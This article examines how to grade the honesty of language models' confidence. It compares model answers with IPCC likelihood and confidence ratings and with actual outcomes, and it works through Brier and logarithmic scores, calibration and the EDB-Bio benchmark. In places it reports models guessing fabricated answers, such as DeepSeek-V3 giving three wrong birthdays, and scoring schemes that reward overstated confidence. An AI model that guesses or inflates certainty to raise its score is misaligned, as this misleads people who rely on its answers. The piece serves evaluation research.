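# Grading AI Honesty Against Expert Confidence Instead of True or False

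## Expert confidence scales and the scoring question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer many questions about scientific findings whose certainty varies. Some bodies that review scientific evidence rate that certainty on a fixed, published scale. The most prominent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. It attaches set phrases such as "very likely" or "medium confidence" to its conclusions. An evaluation of a model's honesty can use these expert ratings to check how sure an answer sounds as well as whether its claim is right.

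In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat around the globe, will not collapse abruptly before 2100. Suppose a user asks two models whether it will. One replies that the circulation will not collapse abruptly this century, and the other that scientists are virtually certain it will not. Both have reproduced the IPCC's claim, so a grader who compares only claims would give both full marks. But the first model dropped the qualifier and the second inflated it, and a person who relies on either answer, such as someone planning a harbour, may end up more confident than the experts were. How many marks the models should lose depends partly on what the experts' phrases mean, and those meanings are more specific than everyday English suggests.

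### How IPCC authors rate a finding

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in a short document, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, so that the IPCC's three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and mitigation, would describe uncertainty in the same way.

A team of authors first judges evidence and agreement separately. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the support for a finding. It rates agreement, roughly the level of concurrence in the literature, as low, medium or high. The two ratings together make a grid of nine cells. Some findings get only these two ratings. For example, *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias et al., 2021), the Sixth Assessment's summary of the physical science, reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that human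 influence has contributed to ice loss from Antarctica.

Where the evidence and agreement allow it, the team combines its judgements of both into one confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence rises with stronger evidence and higher agreement, but Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the relationship flexible and give no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

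They also ask authors to reserve the two lowest levels for areas of major concern. Allan and colleagues do this when they warn, with "low confidence", that sea level could rise by close to 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. They cannot rule this out because the behaviour of ice sheets is so uncertain. "Low confidence" here means that support for a serious possibility is limited, so a model that paraphrased it as "scientists consider this improbable" would be wrong.

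If the team can quantify the uncertainty using statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts, it can use a likelihood term. There are seven standard terms, plus three more that the team may use when needed.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely (additional) | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
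| More likely than not (additional) | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely (additional) | At most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The choice between the scales depends on how much the team knows about the quantity in question:

- If the processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them, the team gives only the summary terms for evidence and agreement.
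- If the team knows the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, it gives a confidence level when it can.
- If it can give a range, it attaches a likelihood or probability to the range when possible, and otherwise a confidence level.
- If it can work out a probability for an event or outcome, it gives the likelihood. Its confidence in the underlying science should then be high or very high, and it need not say so.
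- If it has a full probability distribution, it presents the distribution or its percentiles.

Most findings carry a confidence level or a likelihood term, and some carry both. Allan and colleagues estimate with medium confidence that sea level will *likely* rise 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 level by 2100 under very high emissions. "Likely" describes the chance that the rise falls inside the range, while "medium confidence" describes how well the evidence supports the whole estimate. An AI model that reports only one of the two leaves out information, and it isn't clear that either omission is worse than the other.

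### Rules that constrain the scoring

Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". Medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly therefore does not imply even odds, or any other specific odds. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the guidance for the Fourth Assessment had defined the confidence levels by numbers, and the 2010 note kept the words but removed the numbers. An outside review of the IPCC had recommended that authors stop using the scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. An evaluator who converts confidence levels to probabilities with a table from the older guidance is using definitions the IPCC has withdrawn. High confidence is still higher than medium confidence, but by an unspecified amount.

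The likelihood terms do have numbers, but their ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it contains "very likely", which in turn contains "virtually certain". If the experts rate an outcome very likely, an answer of "likely" doesn't contradict them, since any probability of at least 90% is also at least 66%. An answer of "virtually certain" goes beyond their rating, because it means at least 99% and they committed only to at least 90%. A grader who looks only for contradictions would therefore catch the overconfident answer and miss the underconfident one.

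That would be too literal, and so too lenient, because Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information. A reader who knows this convention will infer from "likely" that the experts could not support "very likely", and will be misled if they could.

The overlap also makes numerical answers hard to grade. A probability of 97% falls within "more likely than not", "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely", so the evaluator needs an extra rule to match it to one term, such as choosing the narrowest range that contains it. Converting a term to a number is no easier. "Likely" is compatible with both 67% and 99%, and an evaluator who replaces it with the midpoint, 83%, adds precision that the term does not convey. The note also describes the boundaries as "fuzzy", so answering 89% for a "very likely" finding is hardly a serious error.

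A missing qualifier is sometimes correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state a finding as plain fact when evidence and understanding are overwhelming. Allan and colleagues do this when they call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A model that says without qualification that humans have warmed the climate therefore reports the finding accurately, and adding "very likely" would understate it. When a finding has a likelihood term but no confidence level, the unstated level should be high or very high. A model that answers "very likely, with high confidence" has then added a detail that the guidance supports, but a grader who matches strings would wrongly mark it down.

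The line between a plain fact and "virtually certain" is a matter of judgement, and governments argue over it when they approve each IPCC summary line by line. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's use of these terms, describes two cases from the 2021 approval session. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally", but accepted the sentence after delegates agreed to refer to the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the "climate system". Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the finding that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface was called only "virtually certain" and not a fact. The IPCC authors replied that natural variability can be high in the near term or at low levels of warming, and the final text kept "virtually certain". It would be hard to justify a heavy penalty for a model that stated this finding without a qualifier, when a government delegate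 had questioned the need for one.

### The guidance for the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC is now working on its Seventh Assessment, and a test built on expert ratings would soon be out of date if the scales were about to change. As of early 2026 the 2010 note still seems to be in use, though the evidence is indirect. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for two IPCC workshops in February, cites the 2010 note when explaining how authors qualify findings. Skea chairs the IPCC, but the panel neither reviewed nor endorsed the briefing. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), in which the physical-science group describes its work up to late February, do not mention new uncertainty guidance, and by then authors had already submitted a first rough draft of their chapters.

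The IPCC also kept using the note in the previous cycle, for the Sixth Assessment, and Allan and colleagues restate both of its scales. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, pointed out that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010 despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

One aim of the February workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments. Skea and colleagues mention GRADE, a framework for rating how much confidence decision-makers can place in a body of evidence. GRADE assessments typically consider risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Skea and colleagues regard such frameworks as complementary to the IPCC's guidance and see room for more detailed supplements to it. An answer key should therefore record which assessment each rating comes from.

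The same briefing states flatly that AI "cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings" because the ratings require human judgement about the quality of evidence and about knowledge that experts may not yet have published. Whether or not that is right, a model scored against a published rating only has to report accurately a judgement that experts have already made.

### Two findings to test with

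Two findings from the Sixth Assessment, one from each scale, show most of the difficulties. The likelihood finding concerns hot extremes (unusually hot days and heatwaves). A common summary of it, "hot extremes will very likely become more frequent", poorly represents the current assessment.

Allan and colleagues attach "very likely" to a narrower claim, that each extra half a degree Celsius of global warming makes hot extremes, including heatwaves, more intense and more frequent by a "clearly discernible" amount. Seneviratne, Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim in *Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate*, the chapter behind the summary. They state as fact that hot extremes will continue to become more frequent and more intense as warming increases. The loose version may come from a table in the IPCC's older Fifth Assessment, where future heatwaves were rated "very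 likely".

| Claim | Where it appears | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves will become more frequent or longer over most land areas | IPCC, Fifth Assessment | Very likely |
| Hot days and nights will become warmer or more frequent over most land areas | IPCC, Fifth Assessment | Virtually certain |
| Hot extremes will continue to become more frequent and intense with further warming | Seneviratne and colleagues | Plain fact |
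| Hot days will become more numerous, and heatwaves longer, more frequent or more intense, over most land areas | Seneviratne and colleagues | Virtually certain |
| Each additional 0.5°C causes clearly discernible increases in hot extremes | Allan and colleagues | Very likely |
| The frequency of hot extremes will increase nonlinearly with warming | Seneviratne and colleagues | Very likely |

These claims sound alike, but their ratings range from "very likely" to no qualifier at all. An evaluator who paired the loose summary with "very likely" would mark a model down for answering "virtually certain", even though the model's answer would be more defensible. The half-degree claim is the one to use, with its exact wording.

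The Atlantic finding is an example of a statement with a confidence level but no probability. The IPCC has medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse abruptly before 2100. This finding covers only an abrupt collapse, and the IPCC still projects that the circulation will decline over the century.

Human writers already report this finding differently. The Met Office's *Climate change*, a 2025 article from the British national weather service, repeats it with the "medium confidence" rating and adds that a new study supports it. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, says the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 "unlikely". That is a reasonable paraphrase in ordinary English, but on the IPCC's scale "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, which the IPCC did not assign to this finding. The paraphrase also drops the word "abrupt". A model that gave Carbon Brief's answer would be hard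 to score because it would have switched from the confidence scale to the likelihood scale, and there is no agreed number of steps between "medium confidence" that something will not happen and "unlikely" that it will.

### Calibration and the four standards

Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its answer, in words ("almost surely") or as a number ("90%"). An answer without a qualifier also has a stated confidence, since a bare assertion normally sounds certain.

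A model is well calibrated if, over many claims, the probabilities it states match how often the claims are true. If it assigns 90% to each of a hundred claims, it is well calibrated at that level when about ninety are true and overconfident when only seventy are. Calibration describes a set of answers, so nobody can tell from the Atlantic answer alone whether a model is well calibrated. It also can't be calculated from confidence levels, because they aren't probabilities.

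The IPCC uses "calibrated" differently, to mean that terms such as "very likely" have agreed definitions. This does not guarantee that 90% or more of its "very likely" findings have come true.

With these terms in hand, an evaluator could compare a model's stated confidence with any of four things:

- the truth of the claim, so that confidence earns credit when the claim proves true and loses it when the claim proves false;
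- the expert rating, so that the best answer conveys as much certainty as the assessment authors expressed;
- the model's own belief, so that an honest answer expresses the confidence the model has by some internal measure;
- the belief the reader forms, so that the mark depends on how sure a person is after reading the answer.

An answer overstates when it conveys more confidence than the chosen standard supports and understates when it conveys less, so the same answer can be an overstatement by one standard and faultless by another. In the earlier example, a model said scientists are virtually certain the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly. If there has been no abrupt collapse by 2100, the outcome will justify the model's confidence. Judged against the expert rating, the answer was an overstatement, and it also misreported what the scientists think. If the model's internal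 confidence in the claim is around 99%, the certainty it expressed about the ocean matches its own belief. Experiments would be needed to find out what readers take from the answer, since lay readers often attach different probabilities to phrases like "virtually certain" than the IPCC does.

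## Scoring against whether the claim is true

The best argument for scoring confidence against truth is that a claim's truth does not depend on who asserts it. An assessment body can be wrong or too cautious. If a model weighed the evidence better than the body did, it would eventually get credit under this standard, whereas a comparison with the expert rating would count the same answer as an error. Marking is also easy, because once the outcome is known, evaluators will record the same 1 or 0 without having to decide how far "medium confidence" is from "unlikely".

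### Right-or-wrong marking

The simplest scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore scores higher on average even when *p* is 1%, and adding "I'm not sure" doesn't raise the score.

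"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess when unsure partly because benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. In one example, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was asked for the first author's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

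Their remedy is to announce a confidence target, *t*, in the question itself. The instruction is to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

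At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). If a model is 80% confident, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. Setting *t* to 0 removes the penalty, as in ordinary marking, and setting it to 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested announced targets on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but not often enough to avoid scores below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points. At both penalties, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

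The same experiment shows how the marking scheme can discourage a useful safeguard. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61 because it removed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. With an announced penalty of 1 point, the check raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

A single target is too coarse for expert-rated claims. At *t* = 0.75, a model that assigns 80% probability to the half-degree finding on hot extremes and one that assigns 99% should both answer, and both earn one point if the finding is true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between answering and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". An evaluator could measure confidence more finely by asking the same question with several targets. A model that answers at 0.9 but abstains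 at 0.99 has shown confidence between the two, which fits "very likely" but not "virtually certain". But users rarely state a target, so this test measures behaviour under a rule that seldom applies in ordinary use.

### Scores for stated probabilities

It is simpler to ask the model for a probability and score that. The two most common scores are:

- the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false;
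- the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.

Lower is better for both.

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
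| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier score is closely related to the confidence targets. An equivalent version of the target scheme gives *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Suppose an evaluator averages the score over every target from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its probability *p* exceeds the target. The average is 1 − (1 − *p*)²/2 if the answer is right and 1/2 − *p*²/2 if it is wrong. Each of these is a constant (1 or 1/2) minus half the Brier score.

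Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score by reporting what it really believes. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose a model believes a claim with probability *q* and states *p*. It expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the model's report, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If a model's confidence is 70%, its expected score is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%.

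Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome is essential. Without it, a model that is 70% confident in a claim would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training on that score would teach a model to report 100% for every claim it thinks is more likely true than false.

The expected logarithmic score is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so stating the probability one actually believes again gives the best expected score.

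The scores differ in how heavily they penalize exaggeration. If a model believes a claim at 90%, stating 99% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0081, the same amount as stating 81%. Under the logarithmic score, stating 99% worsens the expected result by 0.144, and stating 81% worsens it by 0.031. An evaluator who is mainly worried about "very likely" turning into "virtually certain" therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but under that score one false claim stated at 100% makes a model's average infinitely bad, regardless of its other answers.

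### Why one claim is not enough

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average, but each claim has only one outcome. If the claim is true, a model that said 99% scores better than one that said 90%, whether or not the evidence justified 99%.

Calibration has the same limitation because it is measured over a set of answers. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day is dry, that doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake.

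A modest set of claims gives little evidence of whether a model's confidence is accurate near the top of the scale, where the IPCC's strongest terms lie. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to each of twenty independent claims, but claims of that kind are true only 95% of the time. All twenty would still be true with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

A model can also be well calibrated without being informative. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated answers to 100,000 questions, with half of the answers correct on average. A forecaster that gave every answer 50% confidence had a calibration error of zero, although its confidence did not distinguish right answers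 from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.25, against 0 for a forecaster that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. Expected calibration error is therefore not a proper score.

### A test on biological hypotheses

To apply these scores to science, an evaluator needs many claims with known results. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built such a set, called EDB-Bio, from public experimental data. It has 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for the main test. They take three forms:

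- a given drug raises or lowers the activity of a given gene in a line of cancer cells;
- a line of cancer cells depends on a given gene to grow;
- a given genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the result of the experiment that directly tested it. A fixed rule turns that result into a yes or no. For example, a claim about a genetic variant counts as supported if the effect is in the stated direction and its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. In the main test, the researchers give the model between two and sixteen other results, some closely related and some deliberately irrelevant, and the model outputs a probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

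One hypothesis is that encorafenib, a melanoma drug, raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach or oesophageal cancer cells. The evidence includes a lung cell line where the drug lowered the gene's activity and a skin cell line where the drug raised it by a similar amount. The hidden result supported the hypothesis, but a sensible forecaster could hardly have been sure.

Half of the test hypotheses are supported, and always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The table compares that baseline with two frontier models, an open model called Qwen3, and three versions of Qwen3 trained on proper scores and named Ibis0. "Ranking" is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen supported hypothesis than to a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than luck. The last column shows the Brier score after rescaling each model's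 probabilities using known answers from the same domain.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranking | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | n/a |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
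| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which the researchers queried in July 2026, did worse overall than the constant forecast. The one exception was on genetic variants, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, clearly better than the constant forecast. Both models' ranking scores show that they could distinguish stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, but their probabilities were on the wrong scale.

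In its standard decomposition, the Brier score equals reliability (the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate supported from unsupported claims) plus a term that depends only on how common supported claims are. For GPT-5.6 Sol the sum is 0.083 − 0.043 + 0.25 = 0.290, close to its actual score of 0.288. The small difference comes from grouping the forecasts. Telling hypotheses apart improved the model's score by 0.043, but poor calibration worsened it by almost twice as much.

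Igoe and colleagues call the models "systematically underconfident", meaning that the models set the probability of support too low, so hypotheses they rated improbable were supported more often than they had predicted. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the models hedged too much. A model that gives 10% to hypotheses that hold 40% of the time is underconfident in this sense, but in everyday terms it is too sure that those hypotheses are false. The result is therefore not evidence that frontier models understate scientific findings.

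Part of the error may come from how the researchers built the test. Only about 9% to 10% of the raw measurements for drug effects and gene dependence are positive, but the researchers selected hypotheses to raise that share to 50%. A model that had learned how rare positive results are would start from too low a probability. Telling the models to assume a 50% starting point improved calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. Rescaling worked much better and brought both frontier models' scores well below 0.25, but it requires known answers from the same domain. Scores on other truth-based tests also depend partly on the mix of true and false claims that the evaluator chose.

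Training on proper scores improved the models substantially. Two of the Ibis0 versions earned a reward of one minus the Brier score for each stated probability. Training with this reward cut the Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 for the version that answers without written reasoning. The classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it, trained on the logarithmic score and did best overall. Some test results had appeared as evidence in the training data, including 53% of those on genetic variants, but removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

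Much less of the gain carried over to new domains. When the researchers trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. It had learned how high its probabilities should be overall, but not which hypotheses in the new domain should get higher ones. Even the improvement in reliability may have carried over only because half the claims in each of the three domains are supported.

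The trained probabilities were also useful for choosing experiments. The researchers used the Ibis0 classifier to estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty, and picked the most informative one. The first experiment chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best frontier model's choice. When asked directly which experiment to run, Ibis0 did no better than the other models.

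### How much the wording matters

The probability a model states for a claim depends partly on how the evaluator asks for it, which a Brier score does not account for. The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed.

Xia and colleagues tested eleven models, all now old, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3. They used ten rewordings of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared the stated confidence across wordings that led to the same answer. The confidence barely changed, with a standard deviation that averaged 1 to 2 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

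They also found that when a model gave different answers to the same question, its stated confidence hardly differed between them. On one set of science questions, the confidence gap between differing answers was on average only 3 percentage points larger than the gap between answers that meant the same thing. For most factual questions, at least one of the differing answers must be wrong, so the model's confidence should have differed more. Its stated confidence seems to reflect how hard the question looks more than how good the answer is.

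Surrounding text can affect the confidence score given to the same reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed a model's partly finished reasoning in different contexts and asked for a confidence score. Scores were lower, on average, under the baseline prompt than under prompts with additional context.

Whether a model states its confidence in words or numbers may matter less. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model stores information about its confidence before it states a rating, and retrieves it in the same way for both formats. The experiments kept the wording fixed within each format, so they did not test the effect of small paraphrases or of an instruction to sound confident.

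An evaluator can deal with most of this by wording the confidence question several ways and reporting the spread along with the average. If two models' scores differ by less than the spread, the evaluator can't tell from the test which model is better.

### Claims that resolve late, never or together

EDB-Bio works because an experiment has already settled each of its hypotheses. The findings in a scientific assessment are rarely like that.

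The half-degree finding on hot extremes is the easier of the two examples to check. The next half-degree of warming will probably take about two decades, and the finding applies to each additional half-degree, so one confirmation would not settle it. An evaluator could check the finding against warming that has already happened, but a model trained on reports of that warming may just recall the result.

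The Atlantic finding covers the period to 2100. An abrupt collapse would refute it early, but nobody can confirm it before then. Until 2100, a truth-based score can't distinguish a model's unqualified prediction that the circulation will not collapse from a report of medium confidence that it won't.

Some findings will never be settled as true or false. The IPCC has a sea-level projection for very high emissions, for example, but nobody will observe the outcome it describes if emissions are lower. The finding that human influence has contributed to Antarctic ice loss is about causes, so researchers can strengthen or weaken the case for it, but no single measurement will settle whether it should be scored 1 or 0.

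Other findings will turn out true or false together. Many climate projections rest on the same models and the same estimates of how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases. If those estimates are too high, projections of heat, ice loss and sea level could all miss in the same direction. A hundred such claims provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.1, the average over a hundred claims would be about as informative as the average over nine independent ones. (The formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of claims and *r* the correlation.) An AI model could then look well or badly calibrated because of one shared error or one piece of luck.

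An evaluator who can't wait to learn whether a finding is true might code it as true because the IPCC endorses it. For the half-degree finding, a model that says 90% would then get a Brier score of 0.01, one that says 99% would get 0.0001, and one that asserts the finding would get a perfect 0. The differences are small, but the more confident answer always scores better. A proper score does not prevent this, because it rewards honesty only if false claims are coded as false, and this method codes every endorsed claim as true.

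The effect is larger for the Atlantic finding. "Medium confidence" has no probability attached, but suppose a model gives the finding a 70% probability. It would score 0.09, while a model that dropped the qualifier and stated the finding as fact would again score 0. The best strategy on such a test is to state every IPCC finding as fact, even those the IPCC has reservations about.

This coding also gives up the standard's main advantage, because the answer key now records an authority's judgment instead of whether the claim is true. Where the experts have given a probability, an evaluator could preserve their uncertainty by using that probability in the formula instead of the 1, but the score would then measure agreement with the experts.

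## Scoring against the experts' stated confidence

Measuring agreement with experts is useful when people need an answer long before anyone can check it. A harbour planner, for example, can't wait until 2100 to learn whether the Atlantic circulation collapsed. The IPCC has reviewed the literature, judged the evidence and published its reasons, and few readers could do better alone. For an unresolved claim, a careful assessment like this is the best available guide to how sure a reader should be. A model that conveys much more or much less certainty than the assessment gives readers worse guidance.

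Forecasting researchers already do something similar. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests AI models on questions about future events, including some from prediction markets. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark scores a model by the squared difference between its forecast and the crowd's forecast from the day before. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd's forecast. The justification is that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. IPCC ratings don't improve from day to day like that, and answers about the Atlantic finding would have to keep their provisional scores for most of the century.

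### Distance from an expert probability

When the experts have given a probability, squared distance is a natural penalty because of its link to the Brier score. Suppose a claim has a true chance *q* of being correct and a model states *p*. By the same algebra that showed the score to be proper, the model's expected Brier score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is the true chance, not the model's belief. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the outcome's unpredictability, so no answer can avoid it. A better-informed answer would have removed the term (*p* − *q*)². So if the experts' probability is calibrated, its squared distance from the model's answer is the expected avoidable penalty.

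For a claim with a true chance of 95%, the numbers are:

| Stated probability | Avoidable penalty | Unavoidable penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.1700 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0016 | 0.0475 | 0.0491 |

The difference between 95% and 99% is small, so an evaluator scoring against outcomes would need many claims to detect it. On any one claim, the gap between the two answers' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.017, roughly eleven times the expected gap. It would take about 475 independent claims for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. With a trustworthy expert probability, the evaluator can detect the difference on a single claim.

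Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when a substitute for the outcome preserves the incentive to be honest. With squared distance, the condition is that the substitute is unbiased, meaning that it can be wrong on individual claims but equals the true chance on average. They tested one substitute, the forecasters' average pushed somewhat towards 0 or 1, on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Scores against it predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did.

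A biased reference is a more serious problem. Suppose experts habitually say 90% when the true chance is 95%. A model will get a perfect score for repeating 90% and a penalty of 0.0025 for correctly stating 95%, so the test rewards it for copying the experts' caution even when it has a better estimate. Unlike in ForecastBench, there may never be an outcome to correct the score.

Squaring also matters when a model is uncertain about the experts' rating. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that they put a claim at 95% and a 40% chance that they put it at 70%. Its best answer under squared distance is the average, 85%. Under plain distance it is the median, 95%, and the possibility of the lower rating has no effect. An evaluator trying to make scores readable can accidentally reintroduce plain distance. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced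 an index for ForecastBench based on the square root of the Brier score. They first called it strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out that the index reduces to plain distance for a single question. The distortion is small if the root is taken only after averaging over many questions.

### Answers that fall inside a range

IPCC likelihood terms give ranges, so there is usually no single *q* to measure from. One simple rule is to give no penalty to answers inside the range and to penalise answers outside it by their distance from the nearest edge. Label relaxation, a method for training machine-learning classifiers, works similarly. *probly* (2026) describes it as giving zero penalty to any prediction inside a set of acceptable probabilities.

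This rule is a weak test of honesty. "Likely" means at least 66%, so an answer of 95% or even 100% is not penalized, although it expresses more confidence than the experts did. Because 99% lies inside every range from "more likely than not" to "virtually certain", a model could avoid all penalties on such findings by always answering 99%. A model whose actual confidence in a "likely" claim was 80% would score no better by reporting 80% than by reporting 99%.

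Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, suggest another approach. They treat a label such as "at least 70% probability" as a set of admissible probabilities, and calculate a model's loss under the most and the least favourable member of the set. The same can be done with the Brier score. The expected score above equals *p*² + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above 50%. For a "likely" finding, the most favourable chance is then 100% and the least favourable is 66%. A model that wants the best score will answer differently depending on which rule the evaluator picks:

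| Scoring rule for a "likely" finding | Best answer |
|---|---|
| No penalty inside 66–100% | Anything from 66% to 100% |
| Expected Brier score at the most favourable chance | 100% |
| Expected Brier score at the least favourable chance | 66% |
| Squared distance from the midpoint | 83% |
| No penalty inside 66–90% | Anything from 66% to 90% |

Wang and Chau train one output of their classifier on the favourable case and another on the unfavourable case, and measure uncertainty by the gap between them. An evaluator could likewise report both the smallest and largest avoidable penalty. If a model answers 95% and the experts said "very likely", these are 0 and 0.0025, a range narrow enough to be useful. If the experts said "likely", the largest penalty is 0.0841, and the range is too wide to separate most models.

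The last row of the table is probably the best of the simple options. It applies the IPCC's rule about informative wording by reading "likely" as "likely but not very likely", which caps the range at 90%. An answer of 95% is then five points too high and gets a penalty of 0.0025, so always answering 99% no longer avoids a penalty. This option still scores 70% and 89% the same. It also assumes that a team chose "likely" to rule out "very likely", when the team might have had other reasons.

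Another option is to ask the model for a likelihood term instead of a number, so that its answer and the experts' statement use the same scale. A grader can still score an answer about the opposite outcome, because Mastrandrea and colleagues note that calling an outcome "likely" implies that all the alternatives are "unlikely". Confidence levels have no such rule, so medium confidence that the Atlantic circulation will not collapse abruptly doesn't imply any particular level of confidence that it will.

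### Ordered categories and the ranked probability score

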